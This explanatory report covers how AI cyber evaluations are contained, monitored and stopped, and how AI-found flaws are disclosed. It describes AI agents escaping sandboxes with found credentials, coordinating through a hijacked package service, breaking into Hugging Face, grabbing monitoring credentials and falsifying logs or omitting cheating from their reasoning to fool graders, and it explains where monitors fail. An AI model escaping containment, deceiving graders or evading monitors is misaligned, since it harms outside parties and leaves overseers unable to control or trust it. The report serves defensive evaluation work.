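The most useful check is to test every route to the internet. Testing only from the agent's starting point can miss the route the agent ends up using. In the Opus 4.7 runs, the sandbox had a direct connection, but Mythos 5 got online with credentials it found inside the exercise. The tester therefore has to try the connection from each machine the agent might take over, with each set of credentials it might find, and check which of the developer's search tools are on.

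A short trial run with an agent is not enough to check a sandbox, because the incidents at Irregular usually happened hundreds of turns into a simulation. METR suggests launching one small run before a large batch, but mainly to expose faulty settings, and it separately advises testers to read back what the sandbox is allowed to reach. Anthropic asks its outside evaluators to have the model itself look for a way out. The model first studies the configuration, then tries to escape under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. It is told to stop and report if it succeeds.

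Anthropic found mistakes like Irregular's when it searched its own recent internal evaluations. Models had used various sandbox misconfigurations, although none had led to a break-in elsewhere. Anthropic concluded that it had been relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

Fictional domain names need rechecking before every run. Irregular now plans to do this continuously. A simpler precaution is to use a domain ending that internet standards reserve for testing and examples, such as .test, because nobody can register names under it. But an agent may recognise the exercise from the name. Where that matters, the evaluator can register the fictional domain before using it.

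The tester should also tell the agent the truth about its access. Anthropic now recommends phrasing limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If somebody has misconfigured the network, the claim is false and misleads the agent, while an agent given the instruction still knows that it must not use any connection it finds.

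All of these checks go out of date when something changes. A new tool may add its own connection, an update may reset a network rule, and a stronger model may find a route that its predecessor missed. For this reason, Anthropic asks for verification before every evaluation. The earliest known incident in Irregular's environments happened in January 2026, six months before anyone noticed the open connection. Anthropic tested several new models during those months, and each test was a chance to check the connection.

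### Whether any test needs the open internet

Irregular argues that controlled internet access is sometimes critical, even though it may let a model cross the boundaries of the test. Its hardest tests are meant to find out whether a model could run a whole attack by itself. Real attackers use the internet throughout, so a test without it is less realistic and may miss a danger that will appear after release. AISI gave its agents internet access for a similar reason, as it wanted them to work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker.

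A tester can meet part of this need offline by supplying the common tools and a saved copy of public documentation, but has to choose them in advance. A real attacker can look at the target first and then find whatever is needed. Running the same range with and without a connection would show how much being able to look things up during the test adds to a model's score. Irregular and AISI base their arguments on how attackers work, and neither gives such a comparison in its account of the incidents.

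The first reason to refuse access is that the test could harm people outside it. A model in a sealed range can at worst ruin a practice network, but nobody can say in advance what the worst outcome is on the open internet, which is why Blunt Rochester asked Meta whether critical infrastructure had been within its model's reach. The danger also grows with the model's ability. An evaluator gives a new model internet access to find out how capable it is, so the evaluator can't know beforehand how much harm the model could do there.

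Network access can also make test results less accurate, even though it is meant to improve them. Agents with a connection have looked up answers and used what other agents left behind, which raises their scores without any gain in skill. Real targets have no published answer key, so an agent that looks up answers isn't doing something an attacker could do. Supporters of access could still argue that agents should be able to look up general methods and tools, as attackers do.

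A simulated internet only partly avoids the dilemma. After the incidents, Anthropic built simulations of several of them, with no real outsiders to harm. In its recreation of the Mythos 5 exercise, that model was willing to commit a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. But the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. Simulations can therefore show what a model is able to do, but they are weaker evidence of how it would treat real people.

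The positions have moved closer together since the summer. AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations and is now building them into its cyber ranges while trying to keep the realism it needs. Under its August practices, Anthropic allowed internet access for outside tests of unreleased models only after working with the evaluator to determine whether they could reliably detect and halt a run that left its scope. In October, it suspended all live internet access for its internal evaluations. Irregular still defends controlled access but has promised a white paper on how to provide it safely.

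The evidence favours keeping the internet off for defensive tests. The repair, investigation and log-searching benchmarks supply the agent with what it needs, and a connection would mostly let it find published answers. The dispute is mainly about tests of complete attacks, and even there it concerns only a few specific needs. The tester can provide local copies of any tools a test requires, and can use a read-only allowlist if it requires a particular live service. Neither works for a test of how an agent uses the open internet itself, so the tester has to be able to stop the run before it reaches anyone outside the test.

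## Monitoring a test and stopping it

To stop a run before it harms anyone, a tester has to notice that the agent has left its scope, decide to intervene and be able to halt it. OpenAI had trouble with all three steps in the summer of 2026. Its agents first broke into Hugging Face eight days before the alert that led OpenAI to shut the test down, and staff had seen signs of trouble since May.

### What a tester can watch

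A tester can monitor a run in four places, each with its own blind spot.

| Place | What the tester sees | What the tester can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Network traffic | Which systems the sandbox contacts and how much data it sends | What the agent does through a service it is allowed to contact |
| Host activity | Programs, accounts and permissions on the machines that run the test | Anything on machines where the tester collects no logs |
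| Tool calls | Each command the agent asks the harness to run | The purpose of a command, and what a program does once it is running |
| Written reasoning | What the agent writes about its plans | Plans the agent does not write down |

Suppose the tester puts the file server in a cyber range and asks an agent to break into it. The range gets its software from a package service that other tests also use, and that service is out of scope. The agent fails, then tries to take over the package service instead. The network log shows nothing unusual, only a connection to an address that every agent may contact. The host logs show a new administrator account, but only if the tester also collects logs from the package service. The tool calls include a login attempt much like the agent's earlier attempts on the file server. The agent may write in its reasoning that it has given up on the file server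 and hopes to find the answer somewhere else.

The tester also has to keep these records out of the agent's reach. OpenAI found that some of its agents tried to erase or falsify their logs to hide their cheating from the grader. None of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors used. But agents later obtained credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, so an agent with enough access could threaten the monitoring system too.

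### Permitted behaviour that looks like an attack

On an office network, a program that scans other machines, tries passwords and creates new accounts is almost certainly hostile, and ordinary security tools raise an alarm. In an offensive test, the agent is supposed to do all of this. An alarm that responds to attacks will therefore go off whether or not the agent misbehaves, and the people who receive it will usually be right to attribute it to the test.

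Better filters don't solve this problem. OpenAI reports that the safety filters in its public products would have flagged its agents' answers on ExploitGym, the benchmark the agents were working on in July, as unsafe. That is reassuring about the products, but ExploitGym asks for working attacks. The same filters would presumably flag an agent that followed every rule, so the tester still would not know which runs had gone wrong.

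Hugging Face was better placed to recognise the intrusion because it had no reason to expect attacks from a test. According to OpenAI (2026), Hugging Face's security team and its AI agents detected and stopped the activity on the company's systems. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that Hugging Face announced this five days before OpenAI said whose agents were behind the intrusion.

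A permitted attack and a forbidden one can use the same methods, so a monitor has to check the target against the list of systems, accounts and services that the agent may use. This is another reason to write the list before the test. Defensive tests are easier to monitor. For example, an agent repairing the file server's code has no reason to scan a network, so the tester can treat any scan as grounds for stopping the test.

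Long runs make the comparison harder, because each step can be innocent on its own. An agent might read a settings file, note a password in it and check whether a connection works. Programmers do these things every day, but together they could be the start of an escape. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that failed in ways the company's earlier tests had not caught. In one case, the model spent an hour finding a way around its sandbox so that it could post its work publicly, whereas earlier models had given up. OpenAI concluded that checking single actions no longer reveals the aim of a long run. It paused access to the model and added monitoring of the whole sequence of actions before restoring access.

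### How many transcripts someone would have to read

Reading a sample of transcripts after the runs finish works for finding common problems but is almost useless for rare ones. Even if only 1 run in 10,000 leaves its bounds, a batch of 5,000 has about a 39 percent chance of containing one, so a large evaluator should expect a bad run before long. If a batch of 10,000 runs contains exactly one bad run and the tester reads 100 transcripts chosen at random, the chance that they include the bad one is 1 percent. The tester would have to read 5,000 transcripts for an even chance of including it, and 9,500 for a 95 percent chance. At ten minutes each, which is optimistic for runs that can last more than a day, 9,500 transcripts would take one person about 40 working weeks.

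A clean sample is also weak evidence that the batch is clean. If 3 percent of the runs, or 300, were bad, a random sample of 100 would still miss all of them about 5 percent of the time.

An automated monitor improves the chance of finding a bad run by selecting which transcripts people read. Suppose it flags 90 percent of bad runs and, by mistake, 1 percent of good ones. In the batch of 10,000, it raises about 100 false alarms. Reading every flagged transcript takes about as much work as reading the random sample, but the chance of finding the bad run is 90 percent instead of 1 percent.

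This calculation depends heavily on the false alarm rate. If the monitor misclassifies permitted attacks as forbidden and flags 20 percent of good runs, it produces about 2,000 false alarms, and nobody will read them all carefully. A more sensitive monitor can therefore be less useful in a security test.

Automated searches also miss things. Anthropic learned of a seventh break-in only after its first review of past runs. Searching finished runs is also too late for people whose systems the agent has already entered. To prevent harm, the monitor has to work while the agent is running, and someone has to act on its alerts.

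### The warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI gave each run its own container with no direct connection to the internet. Agents could install software through a package service that OpenAI hosted and many runs shared. OpenAI intended this to be safer than letting each container download packages itself.

The first signs of trouble came in training, not in a security test. On 12 May 2026, an agent that needed a missing file left a note on the package service asking other agents for it. Other agents found such notes the next day and began to write their own, and the service gradually turned into a message board. By 26 May, agents had also used the service to reach the internet. Around then, an internal team saw both an agent using the message board and instances of forbidden internet access. But the leaders who dealt with the trouble in July did not know about the board or understand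 why it mattered that agents were communicating.

The next warning came on 27 June, when a security tool detected scanning inside the research environment. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym test and found that the agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

This looks like the most damaging decision in the sequence. The tool had worked, and the responders had correctly identified the source of the activity. They may have found the alert less alarming once they knew it came from a security test, since agents in such tests are expected to attack things. But they did not discover that agents had gained administrator control of the package service the day before, and the agents kept that control for more than a week.

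Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy use of the service made it crash. When staff investigated the next day, they found an unauthorised administrator account and realised that agents had taken over the service. OpenAI took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, blocked the weaknesses it had found and started a rebuilt version. The rebuild erased the message board as a side effect. On 7 July, OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests.

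The repair fixed the known weaknesses but not the causes of the behaviour. The agents still faced tasks that no model had solved. Most of the later activity came from a research model trained during the weeks when the message board and the internet connection were available, so it had learned in an environment where both could help. Shortly after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents were back on the internet, again through the shared package service, and by that afternoon they had a new message board. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes this as a second breakout, two days after the clean-up, that nobody at OpenAI detected.

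Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face. They ran code on 41 of its servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI knew who was behind it. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

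Meanwhile, the agents had turned back to OpenAI's own research network. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, the security tool reported unusual account activity connected with the package service. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. During that delay, agents read 956 stored secrets, including the credentials for the monitoring tool, and gained administrator access to a research cluster.

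On 20 July, after stopping the runs, OpenAI blocked the test from launching and removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created. It also asked Hugging Face about some credentials OpenAI had found. Hugging Face recognised two of them from its own investigation, which connected the two incidents. By 23 July, OpenAI believed it had shut down every job that used the research model or closely related models. It then found one more version still running and shut it down on 29 July, ten days after the alert.

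Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI largely agrees. It writes in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and goes slightly further in the accompanying post, published the same day, where it writes that they should have.

OpenAI also regards the incident as a failure of alignment as much as of security. There seems to have been a third weakness, in how the company responded. In late May, on 27 June and on 5 July, somebody at OpenAI saw evidence that agents were doing things they should not have been able to do. Better detection would have helped after 8 July, when the agents went unnoticed for eleven days. Before that, OpenAI mainly needed a rule requiring it to stop when it saw such evidence.

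### Isolation with more than one layer

OpenAI's first remedy is a second, independent layer of network control for high-risk work. One layer restricts what each sandbox can contact, and the other restricts the whole cluster of machines that run the sandboxes. OpenAI has also added technical controls meant to keep a compromised sandbox or service from changing its own network limits.

The benefit depends on whether the layers really are independent. Suppose each one fails to stop 1 escape attempt in 100. If their failures have nothing to do with each other, both fail in

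0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

or 1 attempt in 10,000. But if both layers trust the same package service, an agent that takes over the service gets past both at once, and the second layer adds nothing. This resembles what happened in July. OpenAI's outbound controls refused an agent's direct attempt to reach the internet on 9 July, and the agent got out through the shared service. The simple multiplication also assumes that failures are random. Agents look for weaknesses deliberately, and once one agent had found a route in July, it could tell the others.

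For this reason, the supporting services matter as much as the barriers around the sandbox. OpenAI removed the package service from its research sandboxes in July, and says it is isolating, restricting or replacing any other service that high-risk work can contact.

The second remedy is to run high-risk code in virtual machines instead of ordinary containers. Unlike a container, a virtual machine has its own kernel, so an agent that takes over that kernel still has to break through another barrier to reach the computer underneath. Escape is harder but still possible. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, says that the company had its strongest models attack the new boundaries, and that their findings included escapes from hardened virtual machines.

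OpenAI is also adding tripwires, which are decoys that nobody has a legitimate reason to touch. They suit security tests particularly well because some attacks are permitted in these tests, and a tripwire can detect that an agent has left its scope without anyone judging whether its behaviour looks hostile. For example, an agent may try every password it finds in a range, but it has left its scope if it uses a decoy password that the tester placed outside the range.

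### Monitoring what the agent writes

The third remedy is to have AI models read the agents' written reasoning and tool calls while the agents work. Before July, OpenAI already had such monitors for many of its training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not for the cybersecurity tests. The company now requires them for all training and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools.

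Written reasoning is valuable in a security test because it can reveal the agent's purpose, which the other records mostly do not. The agents in July were open about what they were doing, and their reasoning explicitly described even their attempts to deceive the grader. Some agents wrote that a connection to Hugging Face was probably unauthorised, so a reader didn't have to guess whether it was part of the exercise.

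OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated stages that come before any human response. Probes read the model's internal activity, an AI reviewer examines what the probes cannot settle, an investigating agent looks further, and a final automated investigation follows. With stages like these, a check that uses little compute can cover every run, and those that use more can be reserved for the few runs that look suspicious. Anthropic's two-stage classifier works in much the same way in its public products. OpenAI's monitoring still adds about 20 percent to the compute that the work itself needs, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*.

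A reasoning monitor depends on the agent writing down what it intends to do, but AISI found that models often left their cheating out of their reasoning. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) examines two abilities that could make written reasoning less informative. The first is solving problems without writing out the steps, and the second is controlling what the written steps contain. The study found that improvements in the basic model and some design changes strengthen the first ability, while reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text written by other models can strengthen the second. Both abilities are imperfect measures of how easily a monitor can follow a model, but OpenAI's researchers conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor this way.

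If a developer penalised a model in training whenever its reasoning set off the monitor, the model might learn to stop misbehaving, or it might only learn to keep the misbehaviour out of its reasoning. Testers therefore can't treat reasoning that shows no misbehaviour as proof that none occurred. They still need the network and host records, which don't depend on what the agent writes.

OpenAI's coding product also has a second model that reviews tool calls needing extra permissions before they run, and can block them or ask the user. In preliminary experiments on recordings of runs from the July incident, OpenAI found that this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. Unlike an alarm raised afterwards, this check can stop a dangerous action before it happens, but in a security test the reviewer would also need to know the scope of the test, or it would block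 the exercise.

### What a test made in hindsight can prove

OpenAI claims that if its current reasoning monitor had been running in July, it would have caught the first relevant activity and urgently alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

This is good evidence that the warning signs were in the recorded reasoning and that an AI monitor can find them there. That was not certain beforehand, because the agents might not have written down their plans, or might have buried them in too much other text. The evidence also strengthens the case that leaving these monitors off the cybersecurity tests was a serious gap.

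The test is much weaker evidence that the monitor would catch the next incident. During the investigation, OpenAI used what it had learned to make its monitors better at finding the kinds of behaviour that had occurred. If those improvements are in the present system, the monitor was tested on behaviour it had already been improved to detect. A future agent might behave differently or write less about what it is doing.

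The claim also concerns a case in which the monitor should have raised an alarm. A monitor that paged staff about every ExploitGym run would have passed the same test, but staff would soon have ignored it. To judge the monitor, a reader would need to know how often it pages staff about runs that stay within scope.

An earlier alert might have protected Hugging Face but still come too late for other targets. The break-in at Hugging Face began early on 11 July, so an alert "more than a day" earlier could have come as late as the early hours of 10 July. By then, agents had been on the internet for two days. On 9 July, they had taken over an application run by a customer of Modal, another cloud company.

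Finally, the test covers the monitor but not the people who would have received the alert. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, an alert reached the right staff, but the run continued.

An incident that happens after the monitor is in place is a fairer test, because nobody could have tuned the system to it. On 20 September, during training at OpenAI, a research model in an environment that was supposed to be closed contacted an outside chatbot for help with a question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. This incident is better evidence for the monitor than the reconstruction of July's events, but it is only one case, and the incidents a monitor caught can't show how many it missed.

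OpenAI says it also tests its monitors on simulated attacks and audits its current internal traffic. Simulated attacks can include behaviour the monitors' designers have not seen, and an audit can find false alarms and misses.

### Deciding to stop

The detection on 20 September was fast, but the automatic shutdown that should have followed the alert did not work. The run went on for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand.

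Under rules dating from August, OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes when a monitor finds something worrying. The most severe alerts, such as those for an agent crossing a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The second of these time limits matters more because it requires staff to stop a run unless they can show that nothing is wrong. On 27 June, they let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, an explanation such as "this is a security test" would not be enough unless it also accounted for the agents' use of the package service.

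The rule will sometimes stop harmless runs, which wastes time and computing. That seems acceptable, since a tester can usually restart a paused run, while nobody can undo a break-in at another company. It stays acceptable only if false alarms are uncommon, because responders who received severe alerts every hour would face pressure to declare them false quickly.

An hour can also be too long. If OpenAI took the full 30 minutes to notify staff and they took the full 30 minutes to decide, the agent could work for another hour. On 11 July, agents put Hugging Face's credentials on their message board, where any other agent could use them, within 26 minutes of first getting data out of its servers. When an event is clear enough, a machine should therefore stop the run without waiting for anyone. OpenAI said in August that it was working on ending tests automatically when the people paged do not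 respond. By November, its systems automatically halted a job if monitoring detected that a model had reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report.

For other alerts, the tester can decide in advance which ones require a response and how strong it should be. OpenAI's plan lists attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents or runs, and getting past another organisation's security controls. It also calls for clarity about who has the authority to stop a run and who can approve restarting it. The need for approval to restart is easy to overlook. OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July, two days after discovering that agents had taken over the package service and before it understood why they had done so.

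### Halting the agents within 35 seconds

Stopping a test can take time even after someone has decided to do it. On 19 July, the alert pointed to accounts on the package service, and staff only later connected it with ExploitGym. They had to work out which of many jobs were responsible before they could stop those jobs.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system of the same name that tracks every research job in which a model produces output. The system halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, explains how. An agent must request each step from the model, so each request is an opportunity to stop it. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identifier to Control Room. The next time that job requests output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission,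 and refuses the request if it does not. The halt can take up to 35 seconds because the software keeps recent permissions in temporary storage instead of looking them up for every request. OpenAI wants to make the halt immediate.

The system also refuses all requests if Control Room breaks down, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it, which engineers call failing closed. An agent therefore gains nothing by disabling the stop mechanism. This is a realistic concern because agents obtained credentials for the monitoring tool in July. Failing closed also addresses the fault of 20 September, because a job needs continuing permission to run, so stopping it doesn't depend on a shutdown order arriving. The drawback is that a failure in Control Room also stops legitimate research.

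If staff had taken the full 30 minutes to decide on 19 July, and the halt had then taken 35 seconds, the agents would have stopped by about 12:34. They read the stored secrets at 14:43, about two hours later. This calculation is also made in hindsight, and it assumes that the alert would have counted as severe and that staff would have quickly identified the right jobs.

Halting the model stops an agent from making new decisions, but programs it has already started can keep running, and accounts it has created stay open. So the tester also has to cut off the sandbox's network connection, shut down its machines and cancel every credential the agents could have used. Control Room can't do this on another company's systems. On 20 July, OpenAI had to contact Hugging Face so that Hugging Face could replace the credentials the agents had taken, two of which it had already replaced.

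## Testing software in real use with permission

In a practice system, the tester usually knows where the flaw is and can delete everything when the run ends. With software that people rely on, the tester has no list of flaws to check findings against, and any flaw an agent finds puts users at risk until someone fixes it. The tester needs permission and a safe place to work, and someone has to check each finding and report it to the people who can fix it.

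### From permission to publication

Suppose the file server is now an open-source product installed in thousands of offices. Its licence lets anyone download and run the code, so a tester can set up a private copy with invented documents and let an agent attack it. Attacking an office's own server would still require the office's consent. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic looks for flaws in open-source software, and in closed-source software only where it has authorisation.

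Testing on a private copy of software protects users, but the copy has to resemble what they run. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) makes this point about PHP, a programming language used across much of the web. A crash that appears only on one custom build reveals little about the PHP that people use, so the security team tries to reproduce each report on standard builds for several operating systems.

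Since there is no answer key, a person has to confirm that the flaw is real and judge how serious it is. The tester then tells the maintainer privately and publishes the details only after a fix is out or a deadline has passed. Security researchers call this coordinated disclosure and the period of secrecy an embargo. The usual deadline is 90 days after discovery. If a patch comes sooner, researchers wait about 45 days after its release before publishing the details, so that users have time to install it.

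From 1 January 2027, Anthropic will shorten its deadlines for disclosing the flaws it reports. It will aim to share details after 30 days for serious flaws and 45 days for others, or once a patch is out if that is sooner. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days. If attackers are already using the flaw, the target drops to 7 days. Anthropic will normally withhold full technical details until 30 days after the patch. Shorter deadlines make sense if attackers with similar models are likely to find the same flaws soon, but they leave maintainers less time to write a fix that works. Anthropic also promises to try to agree on a pace with a project before sending it a large batch of findings.

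### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 to test whether software could find and repair flaws without human help. Trail of Bits (2025), the security firm that came second, explains that teams scored points for finding a flaw, proving it existed and patching it correctly, with credit for speed and accuracy. The rules prohibited human interaction. In the final, seven systems ran for about 143 hours, according to *SoK* (2026), an academic review of the contest. In August 2025, DARPA announced that Team Atlanta, a group from several universities and Samsung Research, had won the first prize of $4 million.

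The organisers planted flaws in real open-source projects, and the seven systems together found 54 of them and patched 43. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives a total of 70 planted flaws, which means the systems found 77 percent and patched 61 percent. DARPA's results page gives 86 and 68 percent, which match a total of 63, so the two sources seem to use different totals. On either total, the systems did far better than in the semifinal a year earlier, when they found 37 percent and patched 25 percent.

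The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care* reports that the teams supplied 11 patches for these and that the organisers were disclosing the flaws to the projects' maintainers. Maintainers had found and patched one of the flaws in parallel.

DARPA puts the average cost at about $152 per task and compares it with bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay for reported flaws, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. The cost per flaw was higher, at about $5,000, because the teams spent $359,000 on computing and AI models and together found 72 different flaws. At $152 per task, the same spending covers roughly 2,400 successful tasks. A task could be a proof, a patch or an assessment of someone else's report, and several teams could succeed at the same one. A software owner who ran one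 system instead of seven would probably pay less than $5,000 per flaw, though neither figure includes the cost of building the systems.

DARPA released four of the seven systems immediately and planned to release the other three within weeks, according to The Record's *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025* (2025). It then offered the finalists $1.4 million to use their systems on important open-source software. Cybersecurity Dive reports that DARPA reviewed the teams' proposals, tracked how they dealt with maintainers and paid at most $10,000 per project. By the programme's end in March 2026, the teams had found 83 more flaws.

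### Strong models for selected defenders

In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it was unwilling to release to the public. The partners build or maintain software that many others depend on, and Anthropic wanted them to repair it before equally capable models became widely available. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced an expansion to about 150 more organisations, each of which had to meet the company's requirements.

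The partners first worked under confidentiality agreements that they had asked for. Tech Brew reports that Anthropic later loosened these agreements so that partners could share findings and good practice with other companies and the public.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, but gives no total for how many they had fixed. Some partners, including Mozilla, published their own results. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

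OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak, which offers trusted defenders a specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a branch of Daybreak for open-source projects, in which security engineers review the model's findings and help write the fixes. More than 30 projects signed up. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that in the first week, engineers and models found hundreds of bugs and filed 64 proposed code changes and 51 issues across 19 projects. The counts of changes and issues include everything the engineers submitted, whether or not the maintainers accepted it.

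Restricting access keeps a model that is good at attacking software away from most attackers, but it also excludes defenders the developer doesn't know. Daubois writes that PHP's access to Claude Mythos came mostly through contacts at Alpha-Omega, a project that funds open-source security, and credits the PHP Foundation with making such access possible. A volunteer who maintains a small but widely used library may have neither contacts like these nor a foundation.

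### What happened to the findings

Besides the partners' work, Anthropic has used its models to scan open-source software itself. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of what has become of the results. On 2 November it stood as follows:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
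| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without independent review | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Known to be patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12 percent of the 5,087 flaws reported to them. Most findings had not reached maintainers, because people could not check and report them as fast as the models produced them. Anthropic acknowledges that it has confirmed many flaws that it lacks the capacity to report.

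Fixing a flaw takes longer than writing the patch. In the AI Cyber Challenge final, the systems took 45 minutes on average to write one. The serious flaws that Mythos Preview found in open-source projects took two weeks on average to patch, because a maintainer has to understand the flaw, choose a repair that doesn't break other people's programs and release it. Repairs are faster when whoever finds the flaw owns the code. By May, Anthropic's business customers had used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly in their own software. By then, open-source maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them.

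Critics consider even the official figures generous. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 more than in September. Anthropic's own count of patches rose from 421 in early September to 629 in November. VulnCheck sells information about software flaws, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but Anthropic's page does not explain the gap between the two counts. The lower number is probably an undercount, since VulnCheck itself has found 442 published flaw records that credit Anthropic. Between early September and November, Anthropic's models also added 11,813 possible flaws, or about 57 for every new patch.

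In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier objects that Anthropic withholds the details and expects people to trust it. Anthropic has a good reason for secrecy, because publishing an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. Its ledger, first published on the same day as the May update, partly addresses this objection. For each finding, the ledger contains a hash, a short code computed from the finding's details that does not reveal them. When Anthropic later publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches the ledger. A match shows that Anthropic did not alter the finding after listing it, but not that the finding was a real or serious flaw.

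### The PHP emergency fixes

On 21 October 2026, the PHP project released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that could let an attacker run code on a server. By then, an AI-assisted audit had made an old suspicion urgent, and the plan for disclosing the flaws had partly failed.

According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer noticed the first signs of one of the flaws in 2024 while fixing something else. Nobody knew how to exploit it at the time. Each possible fix risked breaking existing software or causing new problems, and the security team, which decided by consensus, could not agree on one. Work stalled and restarted for months, a delay the foundation calls "a structural failure".

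In July 2026, the security firm Calif began auditing PHP under Patch the Planet. On 11 August, one of its researchers reported that an attack was possible, and OpenAI independently reported the same cause that day. The security firm Wiz made another report later that month. Fixing the problem became the top priority for everyone at the foundation who worked on security, and they eventually worked around the clock, including weekends.

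The fix took 71 days from Calif's report, which is within the usual 90 days. From January, Anthropic will allow only 30 days for serious flaws, or 44 with an extension. It reserves the right to adjust a deadline when a repair is exceptionally complex, and a flaw like this one would need that exception under the new limits.

The embargo broke two days before the planned release. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) describes how rumours spread on social media and how Calif mistakenly published a video of a working attack, which kept circulating after the firm deleted it. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* covers a forum user who passed on news of the flaws without knowing it was secret. The foundation brought the release forward by a day but could not publish immediately because it was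 still packaging the fix.

Early on 21 October, before the release, the software distributor Chainguard sent the fix to its users. Distributors had received the patch in advance so that their users could update as soon as the embargo ended. The foundation objected that attackers could now study Chainguard's version and work out the flaw while everyone else waited for the fix. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, reports that Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, justified the early release by citing reports of attacks. Barnes finds those reports unconvincing.

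The evidence on that point conflicts. The foundation examined several attack programs circulating on the evening of 20 October and found none that worked. But Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to 17 October, before the leak. If that is right, attackers already knew about the flaw, and waiting put users at risk. That would have been a reason to release the fix to everybody sooner, but a much weaker reason to give it to one company's customers first.

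Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline that day, mostly as a precaution. Popular AI (2026) notes in *PHP2Shell* that the downtime does not establish that anyone had hacked the sites. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted. An operator who knew on 21 October that a fix existed, details had leaked and hacking attempts were under way had good reason to disconnect a server for the few hours it takes to update. Many servers had no update available because the fixes cover only the versions that PHP still supports. Greig cites an estimate by the security group Cisco Talos that roughly half of the vulnerable systems may never receive a fix.

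This embargo was fragile because the researchers, the maintainers and the distributors all had to know about the flaws for users to get a tested fix on the first day. Each additional group increased the risk of a leak. Coordinated disclosure developed when attackers needed skill and time to exploit a leaked clue. AI models may shorten that time considerably, so future embargoes will probably need a fix that is ready to publish well before the planned date.

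### The burden on maintainers

AI tools have made security reports easy to write, but people still have to read them. Daubois reports that between 1 July and mid-October 2026, the PHP team published 15 confirmed flaws and closed 106 reports that were duplicates, did not describe a vulnerability or could not be reproduced. That is about seven closed reports for every published flaw, and a backlog remains. A duplicate can describe a real flaw, so this ratio is not a rate of false reports. It does indicate where the team's time goes, since ruling out a crash that doesn't reproduce takes as long as confirming a real bug.

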